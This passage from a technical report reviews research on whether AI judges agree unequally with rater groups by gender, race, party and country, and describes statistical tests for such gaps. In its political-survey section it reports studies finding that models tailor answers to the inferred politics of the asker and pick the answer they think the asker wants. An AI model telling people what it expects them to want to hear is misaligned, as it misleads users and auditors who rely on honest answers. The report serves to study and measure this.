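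This result follows partly from arithmetic. If raters split 50–50 on an item, a judge will match half of them whichever label it gives, and if they are unanimous it can match them all. Entropy therefore limits how often any judge can agree with people, but it doesn't show which raters the judge matches when raters disagree.

### Five datasets and their confounders

Alipour and colleagues combined five datasets of offensive or hateful text, with about 220,000 labels, and gave GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Solar 10.7B the same questions the human raters had answered. All three models' labels correlated with the merged human labels, and on three of the datasets they did so more strongly than individual raters' labels.

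The researchers first averaged each group's labels on every post and correlated the averages with the models' labels. The models matched women better than men on four datasets and men better than women on the fifth. They matched Hispanic raters slightly better than White raters on one dataset and worse on two others. The only difference that held everywhere was that the models matched White raters better than Black raters. The table gives the figures for GPT-4o mini.

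| Dataset | Correlation with Black raters | Correlation with White raters | Black share | White share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues' posts | 0.72 | 0.80 | 34% | 66% |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.42 | 0.47 | 9% | 81% |
| NLPositionality | 0.41 | 0.66 | 7% | 62% |
| *POPQUORN* | 0.42 | 0.67 | 13% | 79% |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.45 | 0.59 | 4% | 83% |

Much of this gap may come from the number of raters, as with the earlier correlations for *POPQUORN*. In every dataset, the White average is based on more people than the Black average. *POPQUORN* has about six White raters and one Black rater per comment. With those numbers, a model that correlates at 0.67 with the White average would correlate at about 0.43 with the Black average, close to the published 0.42, even if the two groups held identical views.

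The researchers' second analysis avoids this problem because it uses individual labels. They predicted whether a model gave exactly the same label as a rater, first from the dataset and the rater's gender and ethnicity, then with several possible confounders added:

- *Difficulty* is how evenly the raters' labels were spread across the options.
- *Sensitivity* is how offensive the rater found the post compared with the others who rated it.
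- *Within-group agreement* is how close the rater's label was to the average of the rater's own gender or ethnic group.

They also controlled for the label, because models may simply tend to call things offensive. With this control, pseudo-R², which measures how much better a regression predicts than one with no explanatory variables, rose from 0.015 to 0.213. The table's last column shows the second regression applied to a comparison group that the model matches 60% of the time, about the overall rate.

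| Variable | Coefficient with traits only | Coefficient with confounders | Agreement, compared with 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, compared with man | −0.021 | −0.036 | 59% |
| Black, compared with White | −0.071 | −0.118 | 57% |
| Asian, compared with White | −0.175 | −0.127 | 57% |
| Hispanic, compared with White | +0.049 | −0.045 (not significant) | 59% |
| Difficulty higher by two standard deviations | – | −1.747 | 21% |

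The gap between Black and White raters grew when the regression controlled for the confounders, which suggests that they did not cause it. However, one of the controls may have exaggerated the growth. If a group's average includes the rater's own label, a post's only Black rater always agrees perfectly with the group. The regression then predicts that the model will match that person unusually often, and any shortfall adds to the Black coefficient. Without the confounders, the coefficient corresponds to a gap of just under two points.

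Brown and colleagues reported the opposite result for race on the NLPositionality data, where the models matched non-White raters more often. This may be partly because they put all non-White raters in one group. In the same data, Alipour and colleagues found almost the same correlation for Asian raters (0.65) as for White raters, and a much lower one for Black raters. Asian raters outnumber Black raters by nearly three to one, so a combined group would mostly reflect Asian raters' labels. Brown and colleagues also asked the models about toxicity, although the raters had labeled hate speech, a narrower category.

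Both studies suggest average gaps of a few points on English toxicity and offensiveness labels, at least for models from 2024 or earlier. Their regressions covered only gender, ethnicity and, in one study, education. They left out religion and beliefs about racism, which had larger effects on raters' labels.

### Can a control for entropy hide a gap?

Items may often be divisive because groups disagree about them, so a regression that controls for label entropy could attribute a difference between groups to item difficulty. If 50 men call a joke harmless and 50 women call it offensive, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as if the men and the women had each split evenly.

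Brown and colleagues checked this by removing entropy from their regressions, and the results stayed largely the same. This was expected because when both groups label the same items, each item has the same entropy for both, so controlling for entropy can hardly change the average gap between them.

The more serious problem is that an average can hide a gap that exists only on some items. In this invented example, the raters mostly agree on 80% of the items:

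| Items | Judge's agreement with group A | Judge's agreement with group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters mostly agree (80% of items) | 85% | 85% | 0 points |
| Raters are divided (20% of items) | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| All items | 82% | 76% | 6 points |

A regression would show one modest gap whether or not it controlled for entropy. If the judge sided with group A on half of the divisive items and with group B on the other half, the average gap would disappear. Neither Brown and colleagues nor Alipour and colleagues included a term that lets the gap vary with entropy, so their results cannot rule out that it does. A developer can add this term by multiplying group by entropy, or report the gap separately for items on which raters agree and items on which they are divided.

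It also helps to separate disagreement between groups from disagreement within them, by taking an item's entropy for the whole pool and subtracting the average of the entropies within each group. Suppose two groups of equal size rate a comment, and 90% of one group and 30% of the other call it toxic. Overall, 60% call it toxic, so the entropy for the whole pool is 0.97. The entropies within the groups are 0.47 and 0.88, which average 0.68, so about 0.30 of the 0.97 comes from the difference between the groups. For the coin-tossing raters, that part would be near zero.

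With few raters, chance alone produces some difference between groups. To see how large that difference usually is, the developer should shuffle the group memberships, as in the earlier test for group effects. The items with larger differences than that are the best place to look for a biased judge.

### The Ghost Annotator

An agreement rate counts every disagreement the same, whether the model gave the rater's label a high probability or almost none. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) also uses the model's confidence. It borrows from conformal prediction, which uses labeled items to calibrate how uncertain a model's predictions are. This method gives each label a non-conformity score, which measures how unusual the label is given the model's predictions. A common version is 1 minus the probability the model gave the label. If a rater chooses "very offensive" and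 the model gave that label a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.9.

The method has four steps:

1. Calculate a score for every combination of model, rater and item.
2. Describe each rater by three numbers, the quartiles of that person's scores.
3. Find the model's "ghost predictions," which are labels that no human rater of the item chose. The quartiles of the model's scores on these items describe an imaginary rater, the Ghost Annotator.
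4. Measure how similar each real rater's three numbers are to the Ghost Annotator's, and count how many members of each group fall in the most similar quarter of raters. If group made no difference, about 25% of each would.

Lai and colleagues applied the method to four small open models from the Qwen and Llama families and four content moderation datasets. The larger models were more confident than the smaller ones when they gave a label that no rater had chosen. Developers who send only a model's uncertain cases to human reviewers may therefore miss some of the labels people would most dispute.

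The evidence about groups is weaker because only one dataset, D3code, which contains offensiveness labels from 21 countries, had enough raters from different backgrounds. When the researchers built the Ghost Annotator from the other three datasets, 21–22% of men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa fell in the most similar quarter, compared with 28–29% of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The figures were nearly identical for all four models. Lai and colleagues suggest that the models share a bias from their training text.

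But the African group had 169 members, so chance alone would move its share by about three points (one standard error) either way, which is roughly how far 21–22% falls below 25%. Repeating the comparison with other models adds little evidence, because the raters were the same each time. When the researchers built the Ghost Annotator from D3code itself, the African group's share ranged from 13% to 27% depending on the model. Their significance tests compared the similarity scores with random scores and did not compare one group with another.

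The number of ghost predictions also depends on the number of raters. D3code had the fewest ghost predictions. It has about 32 raters per item, and together they chose 92% of the available labels on average. A developer who counts ghost predictions separately for two groups needs the same number of raters from each.

### Comparing the judge with agreement inside each group

Some groups' labels are harder to match because their members disagree more among themselves. A developer can adjust for this by dividing the judge's agreement with a group by the rate at which its members agree with one another on the same items.

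| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's agreement with raters | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Raters' agreement with others in their group | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Ratio | 0.975 | 0.972 |

The eight-point gap probably reflects noisier labels from group B rather than bias against it. The two groups' ratios are almost equal, so the judge stands in for a member of either group about equally well. If members of group B had also agreed with one another 80% of the time, their ratio would have been 0.875, and noise could not have explained the gap.

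Correcting for chance changes little here. With two equally common labels, chance agreement is 0.50, and the ratios become 0.28 / 0.30 = 0.93 for group A and 0.20 / 0.22 = 0.91 for group B.

Equal ratios do not show whether the judge favors one group, because that also depends on how each group's disagreement is spread across items. Suppose each group is unanimous on some items and evenly split on the rest. The figures in the table then imply that the judge picks group A's answer on 97% of its unanimous items and group B's on 95%, which is hardly any bias. Now suppose each group is divided to the same degree on every item. The same figures then imply that the judge matches group A's majority on 86% of items and group B's on only 80%. The ratio hides this six-point gap because it compares the judge with group B's raters, who agree with each other less. Developers should also report the judge's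 agreement with each group's majority label, using the same number of raters from each group.

Low agreement inside a group can also reflect real disagreement rather than noise. Group B might contain two camps with settled, opposing views, and the judge could be matching one of them. If raters' beliefs were recorded, the developer can split the group by belief and check whether agreement is higher within each subgroup.

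### The alternative annotator test

The ratio has no natural cutoff. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a yes-or-no answer to a related question, whether a judge can replace a human rater. The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Set aside one rater.
2. For each item, find the share of the remaining raters who agree with the judge and the share who agree with the rater set aside.
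3. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as that rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the rater's lead over the judge is significantly smaller than an allowance, ε, which reflects the lower cost of the judge. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
5. Do the same for every rater, correct for the number of tests, and count how many raters the judge beats. It passes if it beats at least half.

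Suppose that, out of 100 items, the judge does at least as well as an expert on 78 and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 84. The expert leads by six percentage points, with a standard error of about six. With an allowance of 0.2, the p-value is about 0.01 and the judge counts as beating the expert, but with the smaller allowance for crowdworkers, the p-value is about 0.26 and it does not. The same judge could replace an expert but not a crowdworker with an identical record, so a report should always give the allowance.

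In Calderon and colleagues' experiments with 2024 models, at least one judge passed on nine of ten datasets under some form of prompting. All six judges failed on MT-Bench with a plain prompt.

The test has a serious drawback for anyone who cares about how well the judge matches each group. Suppose that seven raters belong to group A and three to group B, the groups give opposite labels to an item, and the judge sides with group A. When the developer sets aside a rater from group B, the judge agrees with seven of the remaining nine raters, and the rater who was set aside agrees with two. When the developer sets aside a rater from group A, the judge and that rater each agree with six of the remaining nine. The judge therefore ties with every rater in group A and beats every rater in group B, even though it disagrees with all of group B.

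If the judge agrees with group B instead, it ties with that group's raters and loses to all seven others. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, the ideal judge always gives the majority label. They propose a modified version for subjective tasks where minority opinions matter.

### AltRA-Test

The alternative annotator test also needs the same raters to label many of the same items, which is rare in crowdsourced data. Omar and colleagues designed AltRA-Test to work without this. It does not even need to know who gave which label, as long as every item has at least three:

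1. Draw items at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original set.
2. For each item drawn, pick three human labels at random. Make a copy of the three and replace one label in the copy with the judge's.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human labels and for the mixed labels.
4. Subtract the human figure from the mixed one and add an allowance of 0.1 × (1 − human agreement).
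5. Repeat this several hundred times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repeats.

If the human agreement is 0.40, the allowance is 0.06, so the mixed labels pass if their agreement is at least about 0.34. In simulations with 100 items, judges more accurate than the human raters passed 88% of the time, and less accurate judges passed less than 5% of the time.

Omar and colleagues also tested 18 recent models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with step-by-step reasoning prompts, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. The researchers recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can pass when human agreement is below 0.1.

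Like its predecessor, AltRA-Test favors the larger group. In the simulation described in the first section, a judge that followed the larger group sometimes passed even when it made more errors than the human raters, while one that followed a much smaller group rarely passed even when it made fewer. This difference disappeared as the split between the ten raters moved from nine against one to five against five. Passing with a pooled set of raters is therefore no evidence that a judge serves a minority well.

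For that purpose, the researchers recommend running the test separately within each group, with all three labels coming from its members. They did this with the DICES-350 chatbot safety ratings for 13 overlapping groups defined by age, education, gender and race. Four judges passed the test on the whole pool of raters, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed among Latino raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in that group and two others.

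Noisy labels can't easily explain the failures among Latino raters, who agreed with one another more than any other group did. Their alpha was 0.25, compared with 0.20 for the whole pool and 0.14 for White raters. But the failures were narrow, and the group had only 22 members. Some failures are also likely across 13 tests. A good judge with a 90% chance of passing each test would pass all 13 only about 25% of the time if the tests were independent. In eight of the 13 groups, human agreement was below the recommended 0.2, so a pass there means little.

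A developer who doesn't know the raters' groups can use a stricter variant, in which a judge also fails if it raises agreement by more than the allowance. This catches judges that replace a range of opinion with one consistent view, but it needs many more items. In simulations, a judge exactly as accurate as the human raters passed only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300.

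## Testing for a gap between liberal and conservative raters

The studies that compared models with raters group by group covered gender, race and education but not politics. Yet people who accuse an AI model of bias often mean that it leans left or right. They may be making any of three claims.

| Claim | What researchers compare |
|---|---|
| The model answers surveys more like one party | The model's answers and each party's answers to the same poll |
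| People see its text as leaning one way | Ratings of the model's answers by people from each party |
| Its labels match one party's raters more often | The model's labels and each party's labels on the same items |

Only the third claim describes an agreement gap. Evidence for the first two, such as the opinion surveys described earlier, can suggest which raters and topics to test, but it cannot replace the test.

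### How models answer political surveys

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1,540 questions from Pew polls of 2017 to 2021. Using the same distance measure as OpinionQA, they checked whether each answer was closer to those of Democrats or Republicans. The models were closer to Democrats on 57–63% of all questions, where 50% would mean no lean, and on 75–82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

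The researchers then repeated the 500 most partisan questions with a sentence about the person asking. The ranges below cover the six models.

| Who is asking | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Introducing the asker as a university researcher changed each model's figure by no more than five points. Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that a bare survey question already sounds like it comes from an academic who expects a liberal answer. When they asked the models which option the asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' favorite 75% of the time with no introduction, 87% with the progressive introduction, and 19% with the conservative introduction.

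They also found that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right for the conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80), and they take this as a sign that models adapt to their audience. This is weak evidence because the shift is the final position minus the starting position, so a model that starts further left will tend to show a larger shift even if its final position is unrelated to its start. The researchers also accept that the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" may work partly as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican.

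The experiment gives developers a reason to test whether a judge's verdicts depend on who seems to be asking. A judge often reads a whole conversation, in which the user may have revealed a political view. A developer can add a sentence about the user's politics to otherwise identical items and count how many verdicts change.

### How people see the models' answers

In 2025, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 Americans, who compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies tested, and Democrats saw one in models from seven. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, followed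 by xAI's. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was about four times that of Google's. The average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

How slanted an answer looks depends partly on the reader. Someone well to the right of center may see a centrist answer as liberal, which could explain why Republicans perceived more slant, but it cannot easily explain why Democrats also saw a liberal slant. When the researchers prompted models to be neutral, people saw less slant in the answers and trusted them more.

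The study also found that models were poor at predicting whether people would see another model's answer as biased. A developer who wants to know how biased a chatbot seems to the public should therefore ask people rather than an AI judge.

Community Notes lets X users attach short corrections to misleading posts, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) uses 108,169 ratings to compare 1,614 notes written by an AI system between November 2025 and January 2026 with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X gives each rater a score based on their past ratings. This score closely tracks political ideology, but it doesn't record the rater's party.

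The table shows the average ratings implied by one of their regressions, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful.

| Raters | Human notes | AI notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.754 | 0.849 | +0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.785 | 0.883 | +0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 0.726 | 0.738 | +0.012 |

Li and Bakker conclude that AI notes did better than human notes across the political spectrum, but the advantage among right-leaning raters is so small that it could easily be zero. In a version of the regression that uses the exact ideology score, human notes did better among right-leaning raters who scored above about 0.55, but on the left only among those who scored below about −1.

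These results come from people rating AI-written text, so they do not measure whether an AI judge agrees more with liberal or conservative raters. They may also reflect right-leaning raters' objections to the corrections, the choice of posts or the label marking each note as AI-written.

### Agreement with raters of known party

There is little direct evidence on the third claim. The clearest comes from Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025), who collected 3,750 YouTube comments on CNN, Fox News and MSNBC videos about LGBTQ+ issues for *Hope vs. Hate*. One Democrat, one Republican and one Independent labeled each comment as positive, negative or neutral toward LGBTQ+ people, or as irrelevant. Three models then labeled the same comments.

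| Model | Agreement with Democrats | Agreement with Independents | Agreement with Republicans | Gap between Democrats and Republicans | Approximate 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 59.6% | 58.6% | 55.2% | 4.4 points | 0.9 to 7.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 51.4% | 50.9% | 48.1% | 3.3 points | −0.2 to 6.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.5% | 52.6% | 49.5% | 4.0 points | 0.5 to 7.5 |

The published results have no intervals, so the last column is an estimate. It assumes 125 raters from each party, 30 labels per rater, and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, as in the earlier examples. The true intervals may be somewhat narrower because raters from both parties labeled the same comments.

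All three models matched Democrats more often than Republicans, though all three were compared with labels from the same raters. The gap was widest on the "positive" label, used for supportive comments, where the models' F1 scores were 7 to 8 points lower against Republicans' labels than against Democrats'. On the "negative" label, they were 2 to 5 points lower.

The result may not apply far beyond this study. The models were small or inexpensive and dated from 2024, the topic was chosen because it is divisive, and 98 of the 375 raters identified as LGBTQ+, a much larger share than in the US public. If most of those 98 were Democrats, some of the party gap may be a gap between LGBTQ+ and other raters.

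An earlier study, *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* by Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), is better designed to separate party differences from individual ones. About 20 people rated whether each comment was offensive, including at least six each of Democrats, Republicans and Independents. The raters also guessed how people of other parties would respond, but guessed badly, so asking Democrats to imagine Republicans' labels can't replace recruiting Republicans.

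Weerasooriya and colleagues compared the raters with nine automatic classifiers built on language models that predate ChatGPT. Any two political groups agreed with each other more than the best classifier agreed with people. Democrats and Independents agreed most, with a kappa of 0.43. The comparison is dated, but the labels are public, so a developer could test a current judge against them. On the 1,110 comments not chosen for a particular topic, six raters per party would be enough to detect a gap of three or four points, assuming the same intraclass correlation and an agreement rate near 70%.

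Other studies come close to this question but don't answer it. Wang and colleagues had only three Republican raters and scored their models against the pooled labels. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked models how they would have voted in 1,749 US Supreme Court cases. Every model's votes placed it to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. But justices are not ordinary raters, and the models' training data may have covered many of the rulings.

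For preferences between chatbot answers, HUMAINE's public votes would allow the same test by party as by age.

### How judges handle political text

A judge may label the same words differently depending on who seems to have written them. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, tested this by repeating a 2018 experiment in which ten people classified 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral. The original experimenters had added a party's name to some statements at random, as in "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy."

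Vallejo Vera and Driggers showed each statement to four OpenAI and Meta models, all from 2024 or earlier, both without a party name and with each party's name. The Greens' name made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and the center-left Social Democrats' name made one 6.7 points more likely. The far-right Freedom Party's name made a "negative" label 17.2 points more likely. Human coders had reacted only to the Greens and the Freedom Party. Telling the models to ignore party names did not remove the effect.

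It is less clear whether the models reacted more strongly than people. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, the Greens' name raised the chance of a "positive" label by 22 points for human coders and by 45.6 points for models. The 45.6 comes from a regression that gives each statement its own baseline, while a simpler regression on the same models gave 13.9 points. The experiment therefore supports the claim that models react to more parties better than it supports the claim that they react twice as strongly.

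Party names can also change a judge's agreement with people. GPT-4o's agreement with the human coders (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.68 for statements with the Social Democrats' name and 0.37 for statements with the Freedom Party's name. The two Llama models showed no significant difference. Developers who validate a judge on anonymous text should test it again on text that names a party, and swap the names to see how many labels change.

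AI labels can differ by party even when the comment does not name one. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares AI and human labels for comments on German parties' TikTok videos. Four AI annotators labeled 25–38% of the comments under videos from the center-right CDU/CSU as anti-immigrant, but only 22–30% of those under videos from the far-right AfD. Human raters labeled 19–26% of comments as anti-immigrant across all parties, with no higher rate for the CDU/CSU than for the AfD. One explanation is that CDU/CSU videos often discuss migration policy and attract comments from both supporters and critics. If so, the AI annotators may have mistaken some comments about immigration for comments against it.

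Models may also rely too much on obvious cues when they judge an article's politics. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) used 9,830 news articles that experts at AllSides, which rates media bias, had labeled left (0), center (1) or right (2). It estimated how far the label would move to the right if an article's tone toward Donald Trump changed from fairly negative to fairly positive. The shift was 0.135 for the experts, 0.255 for GPT-4o mini and 0.316 for Llama 3.3 70B. After further training on the task, GPT-4o mini's shift fell to 0.158. The experts' interval just included zero, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the models without further training also exaggerated the effect of tone toward other partisan topics.

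A judge can also be less extreme than people. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) reports that all the models in its test of political stance softened strong judgments toward neutral ones. If conservatives used the strongest labels more often than liberals on some topic, a judge that softens would match conservatives less often on that topic without favoring liberals' views.

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) shows how a published score can depend on what an AI judge treats as neutral. In the study, eight models acted out 20 political scenarios, such as a dispute over a sanctuary city, and three AI judges scored the responses from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). To check the judges, the researchers wrote one clearly liberal response, one clearly conservative response and one balanced response.

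| Control response | Average score from the three judges |
|---|---|
| Liberal | +50.1 |
| Balanced | +15.5 |
| Conservative | −62.3 |

The judges clearly separated the three responses but placed the balanced one left of center. In the main test, seven of the eight models scored between 24.8 and 38.6. If a balanced response earns 15.5, then 40% to 63% of each of those scores comes from where the judges place neutral rather than from the model's lean.

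The check used only one response of each kind, and nobody from either party confirmed that the balanced response really was balanced, so it may have leaned left. The judges agreed closely with one another (kappa between 0.84 and 0.91), but they may share the same mistaken idea of neutral. A developer could repeat the test with a few dozen responses that both Democrats and Republicans rate as neutral.

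The same caution applies to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), where two AI judges gave the same label to 93.9% of answers on political topics. Both judges were among the six systems being tested. The stance analysis kept only answers that both judges labeled the same way, so either judge's label could exclude an answer.

Studies comparing AI judges with human raters have had mixed results. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found a correlation of 0.85 between the median scores of three AI judges and three human raters for the slant of 200 answers. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), the correlation was only 0.626 on 100 answers, taken from the condition where the judges agreed least. The raters in that study were three volunteers from the researchers' own lab. Three raters are too few to represent two parties, so in either study a judge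 could have matched the raters well and still matched only one side's idea of neutral.

### What a gap does and does not prove

A judge can agree more with Democrats than with Republicans without favoring Democrats, because one group's labels may contain more random errors or the groups may believe different facts.

Suppose each item has one right label out of two. The judge gives it on a share q of the items, Democratic raters on a share d and Republican raters on a share r, and their errors are independent. The judge agrees with a Democratic rater when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability q × d + (1 − q) × (1 − d). Subtracting the same expression for Republicans gives

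gap = (2q − 1) × (d − r)

If the judge is right 85% of the time, Democrats 90% and Republicans 84%, the gap between the two groups' agreement with the judge is 0.7 × 0.06, or 4.2 points. GPT-4o mini shows a gap of about that size on the comments about LGBTQ+ issues. That gap could arise without any difference in political values if Republicans carelessly mislabeled six more comments per hundred than Democrats did.

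In Pofcher and colleagues' study, Republicans agreed less with Democrats (kappa 0.408) and Independents (0.396) than those two groups agreed with each other (0.477). Either noisier labels from Republicans or a different view of the comments would produce this pattern. The study's design cannot distinguish the two. Adjusting for noise requires measuring how often Republicans agreed among themselves, and only one Republican labeled each comment.

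The researchers also trained separate models on the labels from Democrats, Independents and Republicans, and ran all three on new comments. The Democrat and Independent models had a kappa of 0.670 with each other, while the Republican model had a kappa of about 0.57 with each of them. This is some evidence that Republicans labeled the comments differently, because random errors tend to average out in training. It is not conclusive, because noisier labels also produce a less accurate model, which would agree less with the others.

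Some disagreements may come from the wording of the task. One commenter thanked someone for a story that showed how badly trans people are treated. The Republican rater labeled the comment negative, while the Democrat and the Independent labeled it positive. The Republican may have disliked the message, or may have applied "negative" to the treatment in the story.

If raters believe different facts, the judge may match one party's ratings because it has the same information as that party. Two people with the same values can disagree about whether a post is misinformation if they disagree about what happened. The earlier test for knowledge also works here, with a reliable source on the claim replacing the note about dialect or context. Any remaining gap may reflect different values or distrust of the source, so it is worth asking the raters which.

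A judge can have a gap of zero and still be unfair, because its leanings on different topics can cancel out, as Skywork-8B's did on gender and religion. The reward models tested in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) gave higher scores to left-leaning statements on climate, energy and labor unions, but to right-leaning ones on tax. Developers should therefore report the party gap by topic.

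### Should a judge agree equally with both parties about facts?

Equal agreement with liberal and conservative raters is a reasonable aim when they judge how offensive a joke is or which of two replies is kinder, but people disagree about whether it is reasonable for questions of fact.

The case against it follows from the formula above. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of a set of claims, one party's raters on 85% and the other's on 70%. If everyone's errors are independent, the judge will agree with the first party 12 percentage points more often, and the gap disappears only when the judge is guessing (q = 0.5). A judge could also close the gap by making the same mistakes as the less accurate party. Either change would make the judge less accurate.

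Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, argue that a model can do well on simple tests of political bias while presenting false balance on settled questions. They instead use panels of experts with varied professional and intellectual backgrounds as the reference. Two experts who applied their standards for neutrality in news answers had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, and the resulting AI judge had an F1 score of 0.86 against the experts' consensus. Most of the team works at Forum AI, which builds judges of this kind and so has an interest in the result. The method settles the hardest disagreements by majority vote among the experts, so the make-up of the panel still matters.

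The case for equal agreement is that whoever decides which questions are settled may lean one way too. Harrison reports that Andrew Hall, who worked on both the expert panels and the study of perceived slant, thinks some of today's accepted facts may turn out to be wrong. But Hall also accepts that an answer can seem neutral without being correct, and that facts or principles may sometimes have to outweigh people's perceptions of slant.

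Training a judge to prefer true statements does not avoid the problem. In the 2024 study of reward models, those trained on truthfulness data still tended to favor left-leaning statements. The researchers tried to rule out explicitly political content in that data and differences in writing style as explanations, and did not identify the cause. Many of the statements expressed values, such as that LGBTQ+ people should have the same rights and protections as other citizens. Evidence cannot settle a claim like that, so a preference for true statements does not explain why a judge would score it higher than its opposite.

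The two aims may not conflict on many factual questions. In the Community Notes test, raters on the left, in the center and on the right all rated AI-written corrections above 0.7 out of 1 on average. The advantage over human notes was largest on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where clear sources usually exist.

A developer can handle the two kinds of question separately by asking raters from both parties, before collecting labels, whether evidence could settle each item. For items that most raters in each party consider factual, the developer should score the judge against a checked answer and compare its error rates on claims that favor each party. If a judge accepts 12 of 100 false claims that flatter Democrats and 4 of 100 that flatter Republicans, that is evidence of bias even when the judge agrees equally often with raters from both parties, although eight points is about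 the smallest difference that can be distinguished from chance with 100 claims of each kind.

For items that both parties consider matters of opinion, the developer can measure the agreement gap as usual. On the remaining items, one party sees a fact and the other an opinion. Neither method is clearly right for these, so the developer should report them as a separate group, along with the judge's agreement with each party.

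## Testing the judge on raters from other countries

Comparing a judge with Democrats and Republicans tests it only on Americans. Many of the rater pools behind published agreement rates, such as HelpSteer2's, are also limited to Americans. A company may use a judge validated on these raters' labels to score a chatbot for people in India, Brazil or Rwanda.

The judge may agree less often with raters from other countries for several reasons. Those raters may want different things from an answer. The judge may score the same text differently in another language, or it may lack local knowledge, such as which medicines a rural clinic stocks. A low agreement rate alone does not show which of these is responsible.

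### Datasets with raters from several countries

Three public datasets link preferences between chatbot answers to people in several countries.

| Dataset | Countries | People | Comparisons | Known skews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (2024) | 75 | 1,500 | Ratings of answers from 21 models | Over 65% White, over 40% from the US or UK, highly educated |
| Community Alignment | 5 (US, France, Italy, Brazil, India) | About 3,500 | 233,319 | Few countries, most of them Western |
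| PLURAL | 20 | 2,000 survey respondents | About 500,000, written by AI models | All in English, and no person made the choices |

The figures on PRISM's skew come from *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), which argues that PRISM leans heavily toward Western and well-educated people. If more than 40% of its 1,500 people live in two countries, fewer than 900 are spread over the other 73, an average of about 12 per country. A developer could therefore compare the judge's agreement across broad regions, but not across most individual countries.

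Community Alignment has far more people per country, and each country's sample is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people labeled each of 2,582 sets of prompts and answers, so a developer can also see where raters disagreed. Agarwal and colleagues criticize its narrow coverage. They say it covers three non-Western countries, but it covers at most two, Brazil and India.

They built PLURAL to cover more countries without hiring raters in each one. They sampled 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in the Integrated Values Survey, in which 156,658 people in 92 countries answered questions about their values. For each respondent, an AI model read the person's answers and background, then wrote a realistic request to a chatbot, a reply the person would probably prefer and one the person would probably reject. A second step expanded the replies to the length of ordinary chatbot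 answers.

Generating preferences from survey answers kept much of the information about countries. A simple classifier identified which of five countries a respondent came from 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% using the generated preferences, compared with 20% for guessing. But GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the replies, so a judge that agrees with PLURAL agrees with how other AI models interpreted a survey. PLURAL is useful for choosing countries in which to recruit raters, but it cannot replace the raters.

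For offensiveness rather than chatbot answers, a developer can use the D3code labels described earlier.

### Preferences that no candidate answer expresses

Even a dataset with raters from many countries can fail to reveal their preferences if the answers they choose between are too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset created to address this problem.

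They began with a survey of 15,000 people, whom the polling company YouGov recruited to match the populations of the same five countries. Each person read 20 of 60 everyday requests to a chatbot in a local language and chose the best of four answers. One answer came from Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers had prepared the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced.

Most of the requests tested one of two dimensions that explain much of the variation in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression. The researchers scored each choice 0 for a traditional or survival answer, 0.5 for a balanced one and 1 for a secular or self-expressive one, then averaged each person's scores.

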